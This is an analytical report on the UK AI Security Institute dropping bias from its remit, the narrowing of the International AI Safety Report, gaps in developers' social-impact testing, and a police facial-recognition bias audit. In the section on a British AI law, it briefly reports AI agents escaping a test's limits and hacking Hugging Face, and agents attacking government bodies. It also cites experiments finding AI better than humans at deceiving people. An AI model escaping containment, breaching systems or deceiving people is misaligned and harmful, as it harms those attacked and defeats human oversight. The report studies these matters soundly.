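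The backgrounds of the people in charge matched the new emphasis. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's interim director was a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute said its advisory board was made up of leaders in national security and machine learning. The Lords committee had wanted the advisers to include ethicists and social scientists. The institute did, however, employ social scientists as researchers and gave them substantial work.

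### Social research under a security remit

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its plan of work, *Our Research Agenda*, within three months of the change. A page by the trade association techUK (2025) places it no later than early May. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is best placed to study.

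AISI began a broad study of AI's social effects, under the name societal resilience, as "a new research activity for 2025", just after ministers had told it not to work on bias. The team planned to use interviews, case studies, field observation and statistics to track how businesses and individuals use AI. It also planned to model dangers including overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that damage people's health, and labour market changes that threaten economic stability. It intended to focus on sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to", a description that would fit a benefits office or a recruitment agency.

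In *Navigating the uncharted*, the AI Security Institute's team narrowed its initial focus to critical overreliance, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. It was also interested in monitoring the labour market and the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice. It chose subjects partly by whether it could feasibly track and reduce the harm. This is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that already have good data.

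The human influence team runs experiments on people, which tests of a model alone could not replace. In one, humans and AIs play a chat game in which a detective tries to work out the gender of another player, who has been told either to tell the truth or to deceive. The researchers can then compare how well people and models lie and spot lies, and check whether some groups of people are easier to fool. Other studies look at one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and at influence too slight for the user to notice.

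AISI now has a large body of research on how AI influences people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen presented the team's findings from nearly 100,000 participants. AI systems were better than humans at deceiving people. In studies that followed participants over time, they sought more time with an AI companion while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to an AI that was moderately relationship-seeking. The emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. In September 2025, AISI also published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and that December its large study of persuasion appeared in *Science*.

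Compared with the list of societal impacts from 2023, the current programme looks like this.

| Societal impact listed in 2023 | AISI's research since the renaming |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Experiments on persuasion and deception |
| Psychological impacts | Studies of emotional dependence, and of whether a chatbot's advice leaves people better off |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | A study of chatbots and voters; plans to model the effects of mass AI-generated content |
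| Privacy harms | Not one of the six risk areas |
| Biased outputs and reasoning | Outside the focus ministers set |
| Systemic discrimination | Outside the focus ministers set, though one aim is to find which groups are most at risk |

AISI's security remit extended beyond weapons and beyond models in isolation. It kept the social harms that a government can describe as threats to the whole population, such as fraud and manipulation, but dropped unequal treatment, which does not fit easily under the word "security" even when it harms many people. This boundary could be awkward in practice, because a researcher who monitors AI in the courts may well find a tool that rates one ethnic group more harshly, and the minister had placed such findings outside the institute's focus.

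AISI says that it cannot publish its full methods and aims because some of the work is sensitive, so it may do more on these subjects than its agenda shows. That is unlikely for bias, since there is little reason to keep work on it secret.

### Where the dropped subjects went

On 22 July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, ended Kyle's division of labour after 17 months by breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was supposed to be handling bias. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and responsibility for the public sector's use of AI. Online safety and disinformation went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science and innovation went to the business department.

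In that announcement, ministers did not say who would take over the work on bias or AI assurance. It may have gone to the Cabinet Office as part of AI strategy, or to the business department, and somebody may be doing it well. But it is no longer clear which department the reply "my department addresses these issues" would refer to. The same reorganisation moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity from the Cabinet Office to the ministry for housing and local government, just as AISI joined the Cabinet Office.

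The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, argued that moving responsibilities would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus, and that the old department had only just recovered from its creation in 2023. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, was more hopeful about disinformation, arguing that a single lead department would give coherence to a scattered portfolio. That leaves bias, unlike misinformation, without a clear owner in government.

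Other bodies have legal powers over the subjects that AISI dropped. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, the data protection regulator can fine companies that misuse personal information, and authors can sue over copyright. These powers and rights existed before AISI did, and the 2023 plan was to add something they lacked.

Regulators lack the AI Security Institute's access to models. The institute tests leading models before release, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and gets priority on public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. A regulator investigating a complaint usually sees a product after it has affected someone, and has to ask the company how it works. The £400,000 Fairness Innovation Challenge was too small to make up the difference by itself. The division of labour between the institute and regulators works well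 for harms that can wait for a complaint, but less well for bias that only someone with early access to a model could find in time.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its subject a year after AISI did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026. Like the first, it covers general-purpose AI (models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks), but only its "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that this makes it narrower than the 2025 edition, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

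| Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and its criminal use | Own section | Own section |
| Manipulation | Own section | Own section |
| Cyber-attacks | Own section | Own section |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Own section |
| Unreliable systems | Own section | Own section |
| Loss of control | Own section | Own section |
| Labour markets | Own section | Own section |
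| Human autonomy | No section | Own section |
| Bias | Own section | No section |
| Privacy | Own section | No section |
| Copyright | Own section | No section |
| Environment | Own section | No section |
| Market concentration | Own section | No section |
| Unequal access to AI research worldwide | Own section | No section |

Work was kept as a subject, and the new section on autonomy covers matters close to AISI's social research, such as the habit of trusting a machine's answer without checking it and the loneliness of some heavy users of AI companions. The scope is therefore still wider than bombs and viruses, but every subject the writers removed concerns what is fair, what is owed or who bears a burden.

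Bengio writes in the foreword that, after "extensive consultation", the team chose the risks with the greatest scientific uncertainty, because careful analysis is most useful there. He adds that a narrower report would also complement other efforts, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The introduction links this choice to the "evidence dilemma", which is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. Governments that act before they have evidence may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may be hurt in the meantime.

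This is a reasonable way to choose research topics, but in a document meant for policymakers it has the odd effect of favouring the omission of the harms that researchers have documented best. The criterion also explains the overall direction of the change better than it explains each decision. Bengio and colleagues do not apply it strictly, since they keep a section on fake content used for scams, blackmail and sexual images while describing the occurrence of those harms as well documented. It is also not obvious that copyright is a settled subject while labour markets are an uncertain one.

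Losing a section matters more in this report than it would in an academic survey, because the Seoul signatories wanted the report to help guide their policies. A subject that loses its section also drops out of the evidence that governments had agreed to share. But the writers, unlike AISI, were not under a minister's instruction. They had full discretion over the contents, and the experts nominated by governments gave only technical feedback. AISI helped run the secretariat. The two changes are similar, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

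The 2026 edition covers a wider range of remedies than the 2025 edition, which Dobbe had criticised for dealing mainly with technical ones. It has a section on technical and institutional challenges, including companies' incentives to keep information to themselves, and another on building a society that can absorb and recover from failures. It lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. But it also lists fewer harms, so the changes are roughly the opposite of what one would expect if technical framing alone explained them.

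The UN panel can at best replace the analysis lost with the missing sections. The General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025 and asked it for a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its brief is wide enough to include bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but it had not yet published an assessment when the 2026 edition came out, so Bengio and colleagues were relying on work that others had not yet done. The panel's reports are not supposed to prescribe policy, and it has no power to compel a company or a government to do anything, so protection for the people affected would still have to come from national law.

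### Elections, security and science

The American changes had a plainer cause, the change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025. Biden's administration had founded the US AI Safety Institute. In March 2025, according to *Wired*, the agency that housed the institute sent outside researchers a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

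The White House went further in its AI action plan the following month. It recommended that officials revise the AI Risk Management Framework, the federal government's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It also wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". Officials were still concerned about bias, but they now meant systems that lean to one side in politics rather than systems that treat people worse because of race or sex. Scientists could try to measure either kind, but the choice between them was political, and an election had changed who made it.

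The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul Statement, also changed its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which removed "safety" from the title and added "science". Governments could apparently still agree on the methods of the work after they no longer agreed on its purpose, and this had made testing diplomatically attractive from the start.

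Britain's change is harder to explain. The institute had called itself scientific since 2023, so its scientific character cannot by itself explain why it dropped bias from its remit in 2025. Kyle did appeal to evidence, writing that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over 18 months. But an increase in one risk is a reason to spend more on it, not evidence that another has shrunk. The change of government matters too, though Labour had run the institute under its old name and remit for seven months. *The Independent* noted that, in the week of the announcement, Britain and the United States had both turned down an international AI agreement at a Paris summit. The timing is consistent with Britain following the United States, but Kyle's documents do not give this as a reason, and he renamed AISI almost four months before Lutnick renamed its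 American counterpart.

Security policy best explains the British change, and an election best explains the American one. Only the International AI Safety Report narrowed for a scientific reason. This weakens the argument that technical framing pushed these harms out, at least for official remits. The science-first approach did make the British change easier in one respect. Ministers had set up AISI as a research team inside a department, with no legal duties towards the people AI might harm, so Kyle could take bias out of its work with a speech and a letter. He would have needed Parliament's consent to do the same to an equality regulator.

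### The argument over a British law

By the autumn of 2026, the dispute had shifted from what AISI should study to what Parliament should regulate. In July, agents built by OpenAI had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering "additional statutory requirements". The House of Commons published the letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her other questions on AI safety were about reporting incidents, containing agents and testing models before release. Within four weeks, reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada had added to the pressure to regulate.

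*UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) described legislators as caught between "preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm". Those worried about catastrophe included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic believing that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The examples of present harm were a false military intelligence report and damage to users' mental health. Narayan resisted both sides. At the Labour Party conference in September, he said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that would surpass human control, because the country lacked the computing power to build it and copyright law hindered training. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

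John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Rules for sectors such as medical devices and financial services might apply to some uses of AI, but Buyers knew of "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Another lawyer, James Arnott of Pinsent Masons, thought that an AI agent could not itself be liable for something like fraud. Birtwistle concluded that responsibility has to rest with the companies that build and deploy the agents, because only they could have changed the outcome. That argument would apply equally to a company whose software unfairly turned down benefit claims and one whose agent broke into a database.

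At the end of November, the focus shifted further towards catastrophic risk. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

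Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Department for Work and Pensions had been attacked the week before, probably with the help of AI. This is serious evidence for putting security first, and the critics who complained in 2023 of speculation about remote dangers would need a different argument today.

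The same day, Burnham proposed an international agreement on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is "a force for good, not harm". Burnham also gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

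Burnham asked AI companies for transparency and offered them AISI's help with testing, but announced no law to compel them. He did promise to pass a cyber security bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on those who cut corners. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, asked whether the companies would follow his principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's review of its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories were themselves worried and had told him intervention was needed.

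Human rights and digital rights groups were asking for a different law, one that would put duties on everyone from developers to users, ban uses of AI incompatible with human rights, and create an independent regulator. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reported on AI in September and based its proposals on equality and non-discrimination, privacy, and the right to an effective remedy. The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November, but ministers had not published it by 17 November.

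The two programmes overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. Both call for openness from developers and for independent checks. A duty to report incidents could serve either programme, depending on whether a wrongly refused benefit counts as an incident, a term that is not defined in Burnham's guardrails. His list does not include the remedy that the rights groups demand. An inspector inside an AI laboratory might discover that a model discriminates, but anyone it had already harmed would still need somewhere to complain and a body able to order redress.

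## What gets measured, and whether harms compete for attention

A remit limits what a public body may test, but companies and universities also test AI, and ministers don't decide what they test. Harms can still go unnoticed, because people tend to test what they already know how to test, and others then treat the published results as the evidence about a model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to identify models that pose a systemic risk, and that buyers commonly use a developer's reported results instead of running their own tests. An official or buyer who finds nothing about bias in a model's documents has no evidence to act on and may assume there is no problem.

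### What developers publish

Reuel and colleagues studied foundation models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. They collected the reports that developers published with 186 models. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers. They scored each report on seven subjects: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers.

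They took the seven subjects from a taxonomy that Irene Solaiman and colleagues published in 2023. They passed over another from the same year, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, because they thought it covered only how models behave. Such a list would have left out carbon emissions and the pay of people who label data.

| Subject | Share of the 186 release reports with nothing on it | Results from outside evaluators |
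|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Labour behind data and content moderation | 92% | 0 |

Half of the reports had nothing even on sensitive content, the subject developers covered best. Outside evaluators did much more on bias and described their work in more detail, averaging 2.64 out of 3, compared with 0.77 for developers. Part of that difference probably comes from the scoring, because a developer who skips a subject scores 0, while an outside evaluator who skips it is left out of the data. The outside evaluators had nothing on labour. Reuel and colleagues explain that they would need facts only the developer holds, such as how many labellers worked on the data, in which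 countries and on which tasks.

Reporting on the environment has clearly declined. Developers' average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The trend for bias is less clear. The average fell from 1.5 to 0.32 between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, its highest since early 2023. Some quarters contain only a handful of models, so a single company can move the average. Comparisons within a company are more reliable, and the ones that Reuel and colleagues describe show declines. Meta gave detailed results on bias for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly.

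Ease of measurement explains some of this pattern. One developer said that sensitive content was easier to pin down than the other subjects, which were "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". But ease of measurement cannot explain the decline in environmental reporting, because a company that could estimate a model's emissions in 2022 could still do so in 2025. Another interviewee said that companies kept quiet about the environment because they did not want to look bad. A third said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run such tests only to help a product sell, to improve business figures, "or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews cannot show how common these motives are, but the decline in environmental reporting is hard to explain without similar motives.

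Reuel and colleagues attribute the silence on labour to a lack of reliable methods. This is only partly convincing, because a company can look up what it pays its contractors, even if measuring a labeller's distress takes a proper study. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, has included wages since 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the disclosure of wages for data work as an example of the index's 100 indicators.

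The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may come from a change in the companies covered. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only six companies have appeared in all three editions. Among these, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth. Companies have scored poorly on training data in every edition, and in the first two they disclosed little about copyright, licences and personal information. Stanford HAI's *transparency in ai is on the decline* puts training data first among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. The same companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, though often with too little detail for others to repeat them. Readers of a model's documents therefore learn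 much more about its answers than about the people whose writing and labour went into it.

These findings are evidence that reports omit social testing. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by AISI and similar evaluators because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity, so their figures can't be used to tell whether companies cut social testing to make room for safety testing. A gap in a report also doesn't prove that the company ran no test.

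### Two groups of researchers

These gaps could have opened without any attention moving elsewhere. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who treat speculative disasters as calculable do draw attention and resources "away from AI's concrete harms today". But Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that some researchers who worry about uncontrollable AI dispute that attention is imbalanced. These researchers and people focused on present harms also disagree about whether resources are zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses.

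*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sets out two conditions for the distraction argument to work. First, talk of catastrophe must cause some change, such as a surge of investment in AI, though the release of ChatGPT may explain that surge better. Second, that change must take effort away from addressing present harms. Executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could have that effect, but somebody would still need to show that talk of catastrophe made them prominent.

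The most detailed study of the AI safety and AI ethics research communities is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They searched the titles and abstracts of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security between 2020 and 2025. They looked for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers whose main subject was neither. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper as safety or ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if it had some from both. About 45 per cent were purely on safety, 46 per cent purely on ethics and 9 per cent mixed.

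Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7 per cent. They conclude that the divide is "not merely rhetorical but structural".

Their own numbers make the divide look less severe. A small majority of authors in the network, 51 per cent, count as mixed, meaning they have work on both sides, while 27 per cent count as purely safety and 22 per cent as purely ethics. The labels are also crude. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "privacy" and "hate speech", so a paper on detecting hate speech could count as mixed because its abstract mentions validation. Human annotators agreed with more than 90 per cent of the language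 model's decisions about which papers to keep, but keyword counts still determined how each paper was labelled.

The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors link everyone else. Ethics researchers were also slightly more likely to be connected within five co-authorship steps to a safety researcher (16.9 per cent of pairs) than to another ethics researcher (15.0 per cent). Among pairs of safety researchers, 23.6 per cent were connected within five steps.

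Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They had good reasons, such as to avoid counting a paper twice, but much safety research first appears as preprints or on company websites. Nobody knows whether including it would widen or narrow the gap. Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, because researchers can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

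Even a perfect measure of the separation between safety research and ethics research would not show that safety research takes anything from ethics research. Two fields may be separate because they use different methods, apply to different funders and hire from different departments, in which case neither can take much from the other. Roytburg and Miller believe that separate conferences, departments and funding streams sustain the divide. If they are right about the funding, the two fields are less likely to compete directly for grants. They describe the distraction argument but say they do not mean to judge it.

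### What safety researchers study

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, almost all of them peer-reviewed, and found that AI safety research covers a broader range of risks than human extinction, although people who argue that safety work takes attention away from other harms often assume the field is preoccupied with extinction. The review grouped the risks into eight types. The most common was "noise and outliers", which covers failures such as a model misreading a blurred image or learning from mislabelled examples. A lack of monitoring was second. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI would let people correct it.

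But this breadth is mostly within engineering. The eight types do not include copyright, employment or discrimination, although words such as "trust" and "accountability" are common in the abstracts. The search terms also shaped the result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and researchers who study noisy data routinely use "robust". Their search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and they left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Their review gives a fair picture of peer-reviewed work before governments took up AI safety, but covers little of what followed.

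*Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) extends the coverage to 2025. Silva and Oduro mainly examine how AI research treats racism against Black people. To do this, they used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, based on their titles and abstracts, as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or something else. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Of the papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27 per cent met this definition, while the two studies' ethics labels mostly matched.

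On this definition, safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), when it overtook ethics research. Ethics research also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213, slightly faster than the conferences did. Silva and Oduro put its share at between 5 and 7 per cent throughout.

This is the best direct test of displacement in research so far, and it mostly counts against the idea. Both fields gained ground on the rest of machine learning. If safety had simply taken ethics' place, the number of ethics papers, or at least their share of the total, would have fallen. The one sign of pressure is that the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025 at the conferences on machine learning and language processing, where safety grew fastest. The counts also cannot rule out that ethics might have grown faster if safety had stayed small.

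The study offers stronger support for the idea that researchers study what is easy to test. Of the safety papers, 94 per cent used automated metrics, meaning scores that a computer can calculate. Only 1.1 per cent used data from human participants, 0.8 per cent used data from systems already in use, and 0.4 per cent used audits. Each of these three kinds of evidence was at least six times as common in ethics papers, though still rare, and 69 per cent of ethics papers used automated metrics. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in the abstracts of 11 per cent of safety papers and 78 per cent of ethics papers. This contrast is partly circular, because Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups.

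They had told the language model to file most studies of social bias under ethics, so to allow for the same problem in their work on race, they also checked the words each abstract used to describe racial harm, whatever its label. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others were about harm that safety measures had caused. For example, researchers had published as ethics their finding that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English.

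Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person as the whole of humanity. They conclude that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or a bias depends on who is harmed. Their figures fit that view, but they also fit the explanation that researchers choose subjects that are easy to study. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks, so safety researchers neglected even the dangers that governments give as the reason for testing. Seventy-two per cent of the papers were on how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave, and researchers can do most of that work at a desk with a copy of the model.

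The ethics figures also complicate the displacement argument. Only 58 of 4,226 ethics papers, about 1.4 per cent, were mainly about labour and data work. Another 190 covered copyright, consent and the origins of data, while 1,778 were on fairness and discrimination. Even the researchers whom critics want better funded rarely focused on data workers, so more money for ethics research would not necessarily reach those workers.

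### What readers worry about

Papers show what researchers work on, but many critics are concerned about the public. They fear that headlines about extinction make people forget about bias and lost jobs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

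They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines and their opening text about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. By the last experiment, they were rating whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

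| Effect of reading about existential risk | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems capable of existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI seems capable of immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm seems likely (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

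Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their significance levels for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised it a little. The only result suggesting that the headlines distracted people came from the second experiment, where those who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check results like this one, and with more participants the effect disappeared. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

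These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants read five short items once and answered straight away, whereas critics worry about the effects of years of coverage. People who rate risks on a scale can also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them.

A minister has a fixed budget and limited days in Parliament, so does have to choose. Official attention also depends on lobbying, expert advice, pressure from allies and how many staff a department assigns to a subject. The public could therefore stay worried about bias while officials stopped working on it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation. The experiments also tested stories about extinction, which differ from a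 government programme of testing.

### Budgets and officials' time

Müller and Spielkamp do offer evidence about institutions. They report that a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of forums in 2023 and 2024. This shows that people concerned about catastrophic risk had access to an important office. It doesn't show displacement, because the position paper gives no evidence of what the forums left out as a result.

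Their main funding figure, taken from a 2023 forum post, is the $336 million they say Open Philanthropy has directed to safety research on alignment. It leaves out funding for work on AI's present harms. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for that work, so its funding was growing too. Neither sum shows what donors would have done otherwise. Someone who gives to safety research because they fear extinction might have given the money to pandemic prevention instead, and data workers would have been no better off.

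Public money is the better test for the 2024 agreements, because governments signed them. AISI's £66 million a year far exceeds the funding for the fairness competition that ministers cited in their defence, but the fair comparison is with what the bodies that enforce equality, data protection and employment law spend on AI. Regulators rarely report that spending separately, since a case about a biased hiring tool is also an ordinary discrimination case. Even complete figures for one year would show only that a government spends more on one thing than on another. Equal budgets would not mean equal effort, because a safety institute pays for computing power and for engineers AI companies also want to hire, while an equality regulator mostly pays for lawyers and investigators.

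Showing displacement requires comparing changes over time with a case where no institute was founded. Suppose an equality regulator has £20 million a year, and its budget falls to £17 million in the three years after its government founds a safety institute. If similar regulators in countries without an institute suffer the same cut, general austerity is the likely cause. If they keep their money, the missing £3 million may be displacement, and the next step is to look for Treasury papers or ministers' letters that show where it went. The same method works for staff and parliamentary time. One could count the officials working on algorithmic discrimination before and after an institute opened, or the bills that ministers dropped to make room for others.

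An institute could also leave the equality regulator better off than its counterparts abroad, even if the regulator's budget is much smaller than the institute's. The institute might bring new money into government for AI as a whole, and its staff might help the regulator understand a model it could not have examined alone.

The removal of bias from AISI's remit in 2025 is the closest thing to an observed transfer of effort between harms, but AISI had done little work on bias before then, so it had little effort to transfer.

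## Bias and rights: what a measurement can settle

Tests can measure bias better than they can measure the other harms missing from the 2024 agreements. An auditor gives a system the same task for people from different groups and compares the number of mistakes for each group. This can expose a fault that nobody would notice one case at a time, and engineers can sometimes fix it. But the comparison cannot settle how many mistakes are acceptable or who should bear them.

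### An audit of police facial recognition

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can search the Police National Database for similar faces. Software compares the picture with about 19 million photographs of people in custody and lists the closest matches. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

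The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to check whether the software worked equally well for everyone. The audit, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a set of about 180,000 real custody photographs split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. Researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. The true positive rate is the share of these searches that found the right person. They ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, so any face returned was a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned a face.

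Both rates depend on a threshold, the similarity score that a photograph must reach to appear in the results. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
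| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women, 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for White women. An auditor who compared only ethnic groups, or only men and women, would not have seen how much higher the rate was for Black women. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent of the White volunteers and 86.9 per cent of the Black volunteers.

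A false match harms somebody in the database, usually from the same group as the person in the picture, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, Black women would make up about 1 per cent of the people searched for and 9 per cent of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. The laboratory found that, in general, the mix of people in the search pictures can affect fairness more than the software's own bias does, and improving the software would not change that mix.

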